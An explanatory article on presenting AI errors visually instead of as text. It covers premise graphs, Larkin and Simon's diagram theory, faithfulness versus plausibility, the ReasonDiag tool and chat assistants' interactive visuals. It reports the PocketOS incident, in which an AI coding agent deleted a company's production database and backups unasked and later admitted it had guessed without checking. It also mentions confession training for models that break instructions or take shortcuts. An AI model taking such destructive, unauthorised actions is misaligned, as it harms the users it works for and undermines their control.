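# Visual explanations of AI errors: diagrams, graphs and highlights in place of text reports

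## Text error reports and their visual alternatives

When an AI system gives a wrong answer or does some damage, people mostly learn what happened from prose. A *text error report* is a written account of what went wrong and why, by the system that failed or by another model. A *visual explanation* is a diagram, graph or highlighted input offered as an account of why a system produced an output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain how machine-learning systems behave, were already colouring the influential parts of photographs in the early 2010s. Language models have since made more kinds of visual explanation possible, because they write out reasoning that software can turn into a graph, and chat assistants can now draw the graph themselves.

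A visual explanation of an AI error can be judged by whether it helps a reader find the fault and whether it accurately represents the system. A diagram may be clear but show reasoning that never took place, or it may be accurate but unreadable.

### What counts as a text error report

The rawest kind of text error report is the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Developers get models to reason in steps to improve the answers, not to report errors, but when an answer is wrong, the steps are the obvious place to look for the mistake.

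A user can also ask a model to explain an output it has already produced. The model generates its reply as it did the first output, by predicting one word after another. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the model has no record of the earlier calculation to draw on, so the reply is just more output that resembles an explanation. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that it could be found in legal databases.

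Sarkar's argument means that an after-the-fact explanation is not guaranteed to match the process behind the output. It may still happen to match, and it can be useful even if it doesn't. In Sarkar's example, someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does far more than how the model arrived at it.

A text error report can also be the model's own admission of a fault. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who said the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the company's cloud provider. When the company's engineers confronted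 the agent in its chat window, it wrote a confession, which Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprinted. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test copy, and that it had neither checked this nor read the provider's documentation.

Some developers now train models to make admissions like this. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for getting models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. The model produces a second output, the confession, which training rewards only for honesty. OpenAI's alignment blog compares this to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that misbehaved keeps the reward from the original task and earns another for reporting itself. OpenAI hypothesises that this leads to honest confessions. If so, the method helps most with misconduct that a model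 can recognise from the text available to it, such as a broken instruction, but it doesn't resolve Sarkar's difficulty about hidden calculation.

### Why long reports are hard to check

A short confession is easy to read, whether or not it is true, but chains of thought are harder. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models and had each of them work through an example chain that contained errors. Three complained that it was too long or lacked a summary. Four could not trace premises to conclusions, because the reasoning branched, corrected itself and went back to change earlier statements. One noticed that the model repeatedly failed to carry forward the logic it had used before. Nine people and one example are too few to establish how common these problems are.

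Chains of thought can be long. For a later test, Chen and colleagues split 13 of them into 2,030 sentences, or about 156 per chain. Only 1,171 of the sentences contained a checkable claim. The rest, roughly four in ten, were remarks such as announcements of what to try next, which a reader also has to get through.

Backtracking adds a difficulty that the count does not measure. A wrong sentence does no harm to the answer if the model later drops it, but a sound-looking sentence that rests on a wrong one does a great deal. To tell the two apart, a reader must know which statements the answer depends on, and in a long chain the relevant premise may be a hundred sentences back. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual presentation a "wall of text", in which readers must reconstruct the argument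 in their heads to find one subtle error.

### A wrong floor area, in prose and as a graph

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their work with a school arithmetic question that asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. The floor is 60 inches (5 feet) wide and 120 inches (10 feet) long, so its area is 50 square feet.

Now suppose that a model converts the 120 inches to 12 feet and answers 60. (The slip is invented; the question is not.) A text error report might run like this:

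> My answer of 60 square feet was wrong. I correctly calculated the width as 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length was 20 × 6 = 120 inches, but I converted this to 12 feet instead of 10, then multiplied 5 by 12. The correct area is 50 square feet.

The same content fits into a *node-link diagram*, a drawing of items as points or boxes (nodes) joined by lines (edges) that stand for relations. Here the nodes are steps of reasoning and each edge runs from a step to a later one that relies on it, which makes the drawing a *premise graph*:

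```
width:   10 × 6 in = 60 in   -->  5 ft   --+

+-->  5 × 12 = 60 sq ft
length:  20 × 6 in = 120 in  -->  12 ft  --+     (affected)
                                  (faulty: should be 10 ft)
```

The node "12 ft" is faulty because it was wrongly derived from a correct premise. The node "60 sq ft" is only affected by that error. Five times twelve is sixty, so a reader who checks only the last line finds no mistake, even though the wrong length makes the result wrong. The distinction also shows what to repair. Correcting the faulty node and redoing the multiplication gives 50.

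### When a diagram is cheaper to use than text

The drawing adds no facts to the prose, so any advantage must come from how easily readers can use it. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) separates these two properties. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer from each one everything that is in the other. The tile report and the tile graph are informationally equivalent because, although the graph omits the figure of 50 square feet, a reader can work it out from 5 and 10. To be computationally equivalent as well, any inference that is quick and easy from one representation must also be quick and easy from the other. Text and diagrams often don't meet this second condition.

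Larkin and Simon treat text as a list, in which each item is next to only the ones before and after it. A diagram organises information by location, and an item can have any number of neighbours. They compare text and diagrams on three operations: searching for the relevant facts, recognising them, and drawing the inference.

Larkin and Simon demonstrate search with a physics problem that has three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, and asks for the ratio of the second weight to the first. The answer is 5, and reaching it takes seven steps with either a list of facts or a diagram. With the list, the solver has to scan at each step for facts that may be far apart. The last step takes the most scanning, because the solver has to find both ropes that hold the second weight and then check everything else to make sure there is no third. Over the seven steps, the solver looks at 138 elements.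 With the diagram, the solver moves from one location to an adjacent one, never has more than two candidates to consider, and finds out immediately if a start is wrong. The figure of 138 comes from a model of a problem solver with a fixed rule for scanning the list. Larkin and Simon did not time any people, so the example explains why a diagram should reduce searching, but not by how much for a human reader.

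Diagrams also make recognition easier. A table of coordinates and a plotted curve may hold the same points, but a maximum or a sudden jump stands out only on the plot. A sentence about a line crossing two parallel lines leaves out the eight angles they form, but a drawing shows them all. Diagrams make much less difference to inference once the solver has the right facts.

Larkin and Simon extend their case for diagrams beyond spatial subjects, like pulleys and triangles, to what they call artificial diagrams, such as the supply and demand curves of economics. If a tax on a product shifts the supply curve up by the amount of the tax, the new crossing point shows at once that the price rises by less than the tax. Markets, like arguments, have no spatial layout, but the graph still helps because it puts the needed information in one place. A graph of reasoning steps can do this too.

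A diagram doesn't always help. Larkin and Simon insist that an arbitrary diagram has no advantage over words, because the layout must group the information that the task requires together. Novices in physics often break this rule when they sketch the forces on two connected objects and draw a force on the wrong one. Someone looking for the source of a wrong answer needs to see each step next to its premises, as in the tile graph. If the same steps were sorted by type, with multiplications in one column and unit conversions in another, every fact would still be there, but the path from "12 ft" to "60 sq ft" would be no easier to follow than in prose. Even links of the right kind can make a graph hard to read if there are too many. A participant who tried the graph tool that Chen and colleagues built said that with many crossing lines it was impossible to tell which node connected to which.

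Readers also need to know how to use a diagram. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw them, and Larkin and Simon argue that this is because a diagram is nearly worthless to a student who has not learned to reach physical conclusions from it. A diagram also saves hardly any search when there are only five short steps, as in the tile example. The argument for diagrams is much stronger for chains of 150 sentences.

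### What the picture shows

Whether a visual explanation is accurate depends first on the source of its content, which can be what the model wrote, what it did, or what it computed internally.

A premise graph is based on what the model wrote, so it can support a claim about the written argument, such as that the area of 60 square feet relies on the 12-foot conversion. The graph does not establish that the model reached its answer that way.

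The source for what an agent did is the *agent trace*, the recorded sequence of its observations, reasoning steps, tool calls and results. The recorded calls and results support claims about events, and could settle a dispute in the PocketOS case. Business Today reports that the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources, but according to the reprinted confession, the user never asked for any deletion. A diagram of the trace would start with the user's instructions and end with the destructive call. It would not show why the agent "guessed", if that is the right word, because the reasoning steps in the trace are only text the agent wrote.

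Pictures of what a model computed support claims about what influenced its output. A *saliency map* is an overlay that colours parts of an input by their calculated influence on the output. The equivalent for text is a *computed highlight*, emphasis calculated from the model's gradients (how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly) or from the effect of removing parts of the input. An *attribution graph* maps estimated influences among a model's internal features, from input to output, for one prompt. For the tile question, a computed highlight might fall on the words "6-inch". That would be evidence that the tile size affected the answer, but not that the model handled it correctly. Sarkar counts saliency maps, unlike a model's prose about itself, among explanations grounded in the model's actual mechanism. They are still estimates, and depend on the method used to calculate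 them.

A *declared highlight* is emphasis that a model adds by writing markup, not by calculation. It can be confused with a computed highlight because the two may look identical on screen, but it should be classed with the model's text.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to a reader. The standard wording of this distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). A third property, *explanation correctness*, is whether an explanation's statements are true of the world.

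Suppose that a model saw the tile question during training, recalls the answer, 50, and then writes out the conversion to 5 feet and 10 feet as its reasoning. The reasoning is correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the model never used the conversion. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that a sound explanation can accompany an answer reached in another way. Conversely, if the model that answered 60 really did use 12 feet, a chain of thought that includes that figure is incorrect but faithful on that point. Redrawing either text as a graph changes neither its correctness nor its faithfulness, though a neat graph may well be more convincing.

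Correct explanations can accompany wrong answers. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked three radiologists to rate how much of the information in AI explanations of chest X-rays was clinically correct. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and the explanations misled clinicians into agreeing. Accepting a system's wrong output is called *over-reliance*.

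Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst outcome. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Language models may be prone to producing such explanations. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju's *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may favour explanations people like over faithful ones, and adds that most evaluations measure plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

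## How a model turns an explanation into an interactive diagram

To draw the tile graph, software needs the contents of each box and a list of which boxes feed into which. The prose report contains this information, but something, usually a language model, has to extract it before a drawing program can use it. The four stages are extracting the content, putting it in a structured form, rendering that form as a picture, and adding the controls that make the picture interactive. Each stage can introduce errors that weren't in the original explanation.

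### Tagging the explanation

Zhou and colleagues used two calls to a language model. In the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a school maths problem with its solution and tagged the facts from the question, steps in ordinary language, formulas, calculations, and variables that hold intermediate or final results. Two more tags record the number of the faulty step and the final answer. In the second, a model received the tagged text and a template that fixes the layout of a web page, then wrote the finished page.

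Here is the bathroom question tagged by hand, with the invented error of converting 120 inches to 12 feet. The tag names are from Zhou and colleagues, but the arrangement is simplified.

```
<fact>tiles_wide = 10</fact>
<fact>tiles_long = 20</fact>
<fact>tile_size = 6 in</fact>

<step>1. Find the width in inches.</step>
<formula>width_in = tiles_wide × tile_size</formula>
<calculation>10 × 6 = 60</calculation>
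<var>width_in = 60</var>

<step>2. Convert the width to feet.</step>
<formula>width_ft = width_in / 12</formula>
<calculation>60 / 12 = 5</calculation>
<var>width_ft = 5</var>

<step>3. Find the length in inches.</step>
<formula>length_in = tiles_long × tile_size</formula>
<calculation>20 × 6 = 120</calculation>
<var>length_in = 120</var>

<step>4. Convert the length to feet.</step>
<formula>length_ft = length_in / 12</formula>
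<calculation>120 / 12 = 12</calculation>
<var>length_ft = 12</var>

<step>5. Multiply the width by the length.</step>
<formula>area = width_ft × length_ft</formula>
<calculation>5 × 12 = 60</calculation>
<var>area = 60</var>

<wrongstep>4</wrongstep>
<output>60 square feet</output>
```

The variables become nodes and the formulas supply the edges, because every variable to the right of an equals sign is a premise of the one on the left. The same tags can also fill other layouts. Zhou and colleagues used them for a list of highlighted steps, a pseudo-code listing and ordinary text as well as the graph. With 500 explanations in four formats, they had 2,000 pages ready before their study began. They used templates because a model that gets the same request twice will vary its wording and order, and they wanted any difference in people's performance to come from the format. (People did find more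 errors with the graph than with text.)

Tags also make some errors easy to catch automatically. In step 4, the formula is right but the calculation is wrong, so a calculator would catch the error. It would not catch a wrong formula, such as dividing by 10, because the arithmetic in 120 / 10 = 12 is correct.

The tag for the faulty step needs more caution, because Zhou and colleagues took their wrong solutions from a dataset whose makers had planted and labelled the errors beforehand. When a model in everyday use gives a wrong answer, nobody has labelled the error. The pipeline can still draw the faulty argument, but the fault has to be found separately.

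The second call is a weak point too. The pipeline Zhou and colleagues describe has no step that compares the finished page with the tags. If the model wrote 10 instead of 12 while filling in the template, the reader would not see the error. An ordinary program could fill the template without that risk.

### Templates, code and generated images

Even with correct tags, a drawing can go wrong in at least four ways. It can drop an edge, such as the arrow from 12 ft to the area, so that the bad conversion appears to have had no effect. It can include a node that the model never wrote, such as an allowance for grout. A label can differ from the data, for example by showing 10 ft where the model wrote 12. The layout can also suggest an order that isn't there. If a graph is read from left to right and the length is to the right of the width, the length appears to depend on the width.

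The number of these errors that can occur depends on how the software makes the drawing. The safest method is to have an ordinary program fill a fixed template, with one box for each variable and one arrow for each relation. If the tags are correct and the program works, this rules out dropped edges, invented nodes and wrong labels, but the diagram can still show a false order. Zhou and colleagues' graph runs from left to right and appears one step at a time, so the width comes before the length, although the model could have done them the other way round. A template is also limited to the content its designer expected, so one for school arithmetic may have no place for a step that the model later withdrew.

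A model can instead write the drawing as code, which permits all four errors. The code may be HTML, the language of web pages, or SVG, a text format that gives the coordinates of every shape and word in a picture. It may also be a diagram language such as DOT or Mermaid. *MermaidSeqBench* (2025) describes Mermaid as a diagramming tool with a syntax inspired by Markdown, the simple notation for formatting text. The writer lists the nodes and edges, and the software works out where to put them. The tile graph takes four lines and a heading:

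```
flowchart LR
  W60["width: 60 in"] --> W5["5 ft"]
  L120["length: 120 in"] --> L12["12 ft (faulty)"]
  W5 --> A["60 sq ft"]
  L12 --> A
```

Without the last line, the code still runs and the picture looks finished, but the area seems to depend only on the width. Valid code is therefore only weak evidence of a correct diagram. The scoring guide in *Flowchart2Mermaid* (2025), a system that converts pictures of flowcharts into Mermaid, gives at most 2 of its 20 points for valid syntax. The other 18 are for structure, flow, meaning and completeness.

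A Mermaid file lists its edges, so a program can compare them with the tags. An SVG file may contain only a line between two pairs of coordinates, with no record of what the line connects. *DiagramEval* (Liang and You, 2025) converted SVG drawings back into graphs. It could take most of the labels straight from the file, but it needed a model that reads images to judge which boxes the arrows joined.

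HTML pages can run calculations, which keeps the labels consistent with the data but can hide the error being reported. A page that calculates every value from the formulas above will show a length of 10 feet and an area of 50 square feet, correcting the model's mistake without showing that there was one. A page about an error has to keep the values as the model wrote them.

A generated image has no list of nodes and edges, only pixels. It can contain all four errors, as well as misspelt labels and reversed arrows. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) shows how two general-purpose image models drew the PI3K/AKT/mTOR pathway, a well-known chain of signals inside cells. One produced a sensible-looking layout with labels such as "mTJRC1" and "mTERC1", and the other produced a decorative abstraction with no labels. Other failures the paper lists include invented elements and inhibition drawn as activation.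 Checking such a picture automatically means recovering a graph from the pixels, as *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) does, and this step can also introduce errors.

### How often the drawings are wrong

Recent benchmarks test models on infographics, data charts and figures for research papers, not on diagrams of the models' own mistakes. The most relevant is Liang and You's, because it scores boxes and connections separately. They gave three models the text of computer-vision papers, the figure captions and a description of each figure's layout, and had them draw 361 figures as SVG. They then turned each drawing into a graph and compared it with a graph of the paper's own figure.

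Node precision is the share of the drawn nodes that match one in the original figure, and node recall is the share of the original nodes that appear in the drawing. For connections, Liang and You check whether a path of arrows leads from the first node to the second in every ordered pair of matched nodes. They calculate precision and recall for these paths in the same way.

The tile graph, for example, has five nodes: 60 in, 5 ft, 120 in, 12 ft and 60 sq ft. Suppose a model draws all five, adds an unconnected box about grout, and leaves out the arrow from 12 ft to the area. Node recall is 5/5, or 100%, and node precision is 5/6, or 83%. The original graph has six paths. The missing arrow removes two of them, from 12 ft to the area and from 120 in to the area, so path recall is 4/6, or 67%. Path precision is 100%.

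The average scores that Liang and You report are much lower:

| Model | Node precision | Node recall | Path precision | Path recall | Nodes per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 51% | 34% | 21% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 37% | 25% | 28% | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 31% | 23% | 25% | 10.7 |

Claude recovered the most original nodes, but it also drew three times as many nodes as Llama, and most of Claude's nodes matched no original node. All three models did badly on connections, even though the path scores cover only nodes that the model got right.

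These figures probably overstate how often a model would draw a tagged explanation wrongly. A research figure is one of many reasonable ways to present a paper, so an extra box in a model's diagram may still be correct. The models also had to decide what to include, whereas tags would have listed it for them. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, read the arrows for the scoring and could have misread some. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 or the current Claude models would perform.

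A generated diagram can lose the structure of the argument and still look much like the right one. Researchers often grade such diagrams with CLIPScore, which measures how closely a picture resembles a reference picture or text overall. Liang and You found that deleting every connection in a diagram lowered this score, but that changing the layout from vertical to horizontal could recover part of the loss. Their path scores had almost no correlation with CLIPScore.

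Similarly, *DEEPCHART* (2026) found that models could produce plausible charts while making errors in finding or processing the data. It tests whether models can build charts from scientific papers, financial filings and other reports, and it scores values taken from the source separately from values calculated from them. In the tile question, the 6-inch tile is a source value and the 10-foot length is a calculated one.

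Image generators do worst on data as well. *IGenBench* (2026) tested ten of them on infographics and reports an average question accuracy of 0.39. Data values were the hardest part for every model, while features such as titles and decoration averaged around 0.5. Accuracy varied widely across the models, which fell into three tiers and included both older open models and recent commercial ones.

Diagram languages would suit error reports better than images, but fewer people have measured how well models write them. In late 2025, *MermaidSeqBench* reported a severe lack of benchmarks, and even of public datasets, for the one type of Mermaid diagram it covers.

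### What the controls let a reader check

Interaction can help a reader test a diagram as well as read it. The simplest control is stepping, which uses buttons to move the explanation forward or back one step at a time, as in the tools programmers use to find bugs. In the tile example, a reader who reaches step 4 sees "120 / 12 = 12" with nothing after it to distract from the mistake. Stepping suits errors that are visible within a single step, but it is less useful for judging how an error affected the answer, because the later steps are still hidden.

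Linked highlighting connects the same item in different places. Zhou and colleagues gave each variable its own colour in the question, in a short summary of the question and in the explanation. A reader can follow the colour back to check that the model copied a number correctly. If the question specified 6-inch tiles and the model used 16-inch tiles, for example, the reader could spot the mismatch by comparing the highlighted numbers. The reader can't tell from the colours whether the model used the number sensibly.

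Filtering hides part of the diagram, such as the steps that don't lead to the answer. This wouldn't help with five tile measurements, but in a chain of 150 sentences it could remove the abandoned attempts and the remarks about what to try next. The reader then needs to check only the statements the answer relies on, as long as the diagram's edges are correct. If one is missing, the filter may hide the faulty step.

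When a reader expands a node, the diagram shows the detail behind its short label. If that detail is the model's original sentence, the reader can check the label against it. But in Claude's chat interface, a click inside a visual sends the model a follow-up prompt, according to Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*. The reader then gets a newly written answer, which is not evidence of what the model wrote the first time.

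The most powerful of these controls lets the reader edit a value and recompute the result. A reader who changes 12 ft to 10 ft and sees the area fall from 60 to 50 learns that this one slip accounts for the whole error, if the formulas in the diagram are right. The page does this arithmetic without running the model, so someone has to run the model again to find out what it would have answered with the correct length.

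Readers can also drag the nodes in Zhou and colleagues' online demonstration. Moving a box doesn't change the content, so dragging is a quick way to see whether an apparent order comes from the arrows or only from the layout.

### Interactive visuals in chat assistants

In 2026 the big chat assistants began to offer many of these controls. On 10 March, OpenAI added interactive visuals for more than 70 maths and science topics to ChatGPT. The examples in OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) include Ohm's law and the Pythagorean theorem. Users can change a variable and see the graph change.

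Anthropic's *Claude adesso può creare tabelle interattive, diagrammi e visualizzazioni* (2026) followed two days later and announced charts and diagrams inside Claude's replies. Claude decides when to draw one, or the user can ask. It writes each visual from scratch in HTML, so there is no fixed list of topics. Anthropic compares the results to a whiteboard sketch and warns that their quality will vary. The visuals disappear as the conversation moves on, so anyone who wants to keep one as a record of an incident needs to save it.

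Google followed on 9 April. *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026) describes a simulation of the moon's orbit in which users set the initial velocity and the strength of gravity with sliders or by typing exact numbers.

The most extensive launch was on 7 October, when OpenAI released GPT-6 in ChatGPT with a feature called Intelligent UI. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that the feature combines text with diagrams, comparisons and working tools such as calculators, and that it can choose the format automatically. Its drawing method falls between filling in a template and writing code freely. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model assembles its answer from a library of ready-made components, and that a compiler displays the interface while the model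 is still writing it. Ready-made components should prevent broken buttons, but the model can still put the wrong number in a box.

OpenAI's training for the feature included evaluating the interfaces for "clarity, usefulness, and completeness", according to a statement in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI gives GPT-6 an Intelligent UI to dial up chatbot’s interactive outputs*. Accuracy is not among the listed criteria, though the list may not be exhaustive.

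All of these features were launched to explain subject matter, not the model's own failures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* that, at the briefing for Intelligent UI, an OpenAI product manager said the goal was to make "learning complex topics easier". The demonstrations were a seven-speed bicycle with clickable parts and a lamb roast whose ingredients changed with the number of guests. A user can ask an assistant to draw its own mistake, but the result will be a picture of an after-the-fact account, and Sarkar's objection to such accounts applies to it in full.

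Zee News' *No more plain text answers?* notes that Intelligent UI is also missing from ChatGPT's Work tab, where ChatGPT carries out longer tasks with files, apps and a web browser. A visual record of failures might be most useful there.

### What a reader with a screen reader needs

Text reports work well with screen readers, software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a Braille display. SUNY Empire's *Accessibility of ChatGPT* says that screen readers can easily interpret the chatbot's text and that Braille displays can make it tactile. Controls are more of a problem. Illinois State University's *Tips for Using Assistive Technology with ChatGPT* (2025) warned that several buttons on the site had no labels, which could confuse screen reader users. OpenAI may have fixed those buttons since, but a model that writes a new interface for every answer can make the same mistake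 each time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not mention screen readers when they announced their visual features.

People using a screen reader need the arrows in an error diagram described in words, such as "60 square feet relies on 5 feet and 12 feet" and "12 feet is faulty and should be 10". The box labels alone don't convey how the steps in the argument relate. Colour coding also needs a spoken equivalent, which can be as simple as the variable's name. Every control has to work from the keyboard, and when a new value changes the result, the page has to announce the change.

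Tags or Mermaid code make the written version easy to produce because the relations are already text. A generated image needs a separate description, which may not match the picture if a model writes it. ChatGPT users can also choose a simpler style of answer, which Zee News says is under "Layout and Visuals" in the personalisation settings. That may be easier to listen to, but someone tracing the wrong floor area still needs to be told which step relied on which.

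## Graphs of a model's written reasoning

The errors in a real chain of thought aren't labeled, so a tool has to find them before it can display them. Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, turns the chain into a premise graph, marks the steps that look wrong and shows which later steps rely on them.

### From sentences to premises

ReasonDiag first splits the chain into sentences and treats each one as a step. GPT-5 labels every step by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt or giving the final answer. A separate pass keeps only the steps that make a checkable claim, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and drops steps like "Let us consider this approach".

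For each remaining step, GPT-5 reads everything that came before and lists the earlier steps that the step directly relies on. The question counts as step 0, so a step can rely on the question alone. These links are the edges of the graph. Chen and colleagues adapted the method from Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues' *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), and they cite its finding that language models recover 90% of the premises. At that rate, if the misses were independent, a path of five links would be complete only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). On the other paths, someone tracing an error backwards would reach a missing link before finding its source.

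ReasonDiag then tests the facts and logic of each checkable step. For facts, it uses an open-source tool called Loki, which breaks the step into short queries, searches the web, and sorts the results into supporting evidence, opposing evidence and irrelevant material. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model has to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model puts the launch in 1992, which a search can refute because the telescope was launched in 1990. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, ReasonDiag still marks the step as an error and leaves the decision to the user.

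To check a step's logic, GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formulas, and then into a short program for Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. In the tile example, the premises would be that the floor is 120 inches long and a foot is 12 inches, and the conclusion would be that the floor is 12 feet long. These conflict, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" and ReasonDiag marks the conversion as a logical error. The next step, 5 × 12 = 60, builds on the error but is consistent with its own premises, so it passes.

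A conclusion can be consistent with its premises without following from them. The usual way to test whether it follows is to add its negation to the premises and check that they can't all be true together. In that test, a valid step produces "unsatisfiable". Chen and colleagues say they want to know whether each conclusion follows, but they also say that a small leap or an unstated assumption produces "unsatisfiable". Their description doesn't make clear which test the generated programs run. In either case, Z3 checks only the formulas it receives, so if GPT-5 mistranslates a sentence, the result applies to the wrong claim.

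### Drawing the spread of an error

ReasonDiag shows the results in two linked pictures. The overview is an arc diagram, with the steps in order along a horizontal line. Faulty steps are red, and red arcs connect them to the later steps that rely on them. Grey arcs below the line connect expressions of doubt to the earlier steps they refer to. A red step with long arcs suggests an error that affected much later steps. Short red arcs followed by grey ones may mean that the model detected its mistake and went back.

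A node-link diagram appears below the overview. GPT-5 groups the steps into sections and summarizes each section. The steps appear as circles beside the summaries, with lines joining premises to conclusions. A red circle marks a step that failed a check, and a green circle with a red outline marks one that passed but relies on a failed step. Clicking a red circle opens the evidence against that step and scrolls the original text to it.

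In one session that Chen and colleagues describe, a mathematics student who knew little about AI examined a 97-step chain for an arithmetic puzzle. The final answer had a red outline. She followed the red lines back to a calculation in which the model should have borrowed one from the thousands digit but had not reduced it.

In another session, a machine-learning student looked at a question about the 1977 New York Yankees. The model first produced some statistics from memory with phrases like "but I'm not sure", and later steps restated them as fact, although nothing in between had confirmed them. The premise graph links these sentences directly, so the change in confidence is easy to notice. Chen and colleagues selected both sessions as examples, so we can't infer from them how often the tool works this well.

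### Eight errors among 26 red steps

Chen and colleagues measured error detection on 13 chains from DeltaBench, a collection of long chains of thought with labelled errors. DeltaBench labels whole sections and leaves out errors that the model later corrected, so a pool of ten annotators, including one of the paper's authors, relabelled the 1,171 checkable sentences. The baseline was GPT-5 alone, with prompts from two existing benchmarks.

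Precision is the share of marked steps that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that get marked. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors found, out of 10 | Steps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 | 8.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5, BIG-Bench prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 | 6.6 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5, DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.4 | 8.0 |

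The last two columns apply the average scores to a chain with ten real errors. A ReasonDiag user would see about 26 red steps, eight of them real errors and 18 false alarms, and two errors would be left unmarked. The plain BIG-Bench prompt would mark 15 steps and find between six and seven errors. ReasonDiag would therefore find one or two more errors than that prompt but add nine or ten false alarms. The DeltaBench prompt did badly, but it was written for sections, not sentences.

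ReasonDiag's precision ranges from 0.05 to 0.79 across the 13 chains, and it is lower on long chains, where readers most need help. Five of the chains have more than 100 checkable sentences. On those, ReasonDiag's precision averages 0.11 by the paper's figures, so only about one red step in nine is a real error. The plain prompt averages 0.32 on the same five chains. On the eight shorter ones, the gap is much smaller, with 0.43 for ReasonDiag and 0.50 for the plain prompt. Thirteen chains are too few to prove that length is the cause, but it is a plausible one, because a mistaken mark in a long chain can spread to many later steps.

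Chen and colleagues give an example of this from a chain with 150 checkable sentences. An early step correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The web search found a related but different claim, which Loki treated as a refutation. ReasonDiag then marked 18 steps in a row, and 98 in a row elsewhere in the same chain.

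### Is it better to mark too much?

Chen and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed errors, because a missed error may leave readers with a wrong idea of the reasoning or send them back to search the whole text, while a false alarm only gives them one more item to check on a much shorter list. They also cite Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett's *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019) as evidence that users prefer recall to precision.

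This argument works if the list is short and each check is quick. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett studied an assistant that detects meeting requests in emails, where a glance is enough to dismiss a false alarm. Checking a step of reasoning is harder. One person who tried ReasonDiag said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that subtle logical errors need more time and sometimes specialist knowledge. The list can also be long. In the chain about triangular numbers, the two red runs total 116 steps, most of what there was to check.

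The graph does make the false alarms easier to deal with, because it shows which steps depend on which. Across the 13 chains, 44% of the false alarms came from an earlier step that ReasonDiag had wrongly marked. A reader who clears the earlier step can dismiss the false alarms that depend on it together. In the example with 18 false alarms, about eight would be of this kind, and the other ten would need separate checks. However, this benefit partly makes up for a problem that ReasonDiag creates by passing error labels down the chain.

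Skipping the unmarked steps is unsafe even with high recall, because they contain two in ten of the errors. Readers may well assume that an unmarked step is sound. Chen and colleagues did not time anyone checking the marks, so it is unknown whether 26 marked steps that include eight errors are better for a reader than 15 that include six or seven.

### What 16 users thought of it

Chen and colleagues also interviewed 16 people from a local university, 12 of whom used reasoning models nearly every day. Each person took a guided tour of ReasonDiag, used it to examine the arithmetic and baseball chains, and rated it on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether the solution was correct. The lowest average, 5.44, was for how clearly the overview showed the spread of errors, which the arcs are mainly meant to show.

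No one in this study worked with plain text alone, and the results are ratings rather than counts of errors found. The ratings show that people liked the tool, but they can't support Chen and colleagues' claim that it is more effective than reading the text. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that question because it compared a graph with text.

The complaint about crossing lines is hard to fix because a complete graph has to draw a line from each premise to every later step that relies on it. The most important premises therefore add the most lines, which cover up the rest of the structure. ReasonDiag can filter steps by type and importance, but filters can hide the faulty step. Some participants also asked to be able to correct a faulty step as well as see it marked, and others wanted the tool to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence.

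### Simpler pictures of the same text

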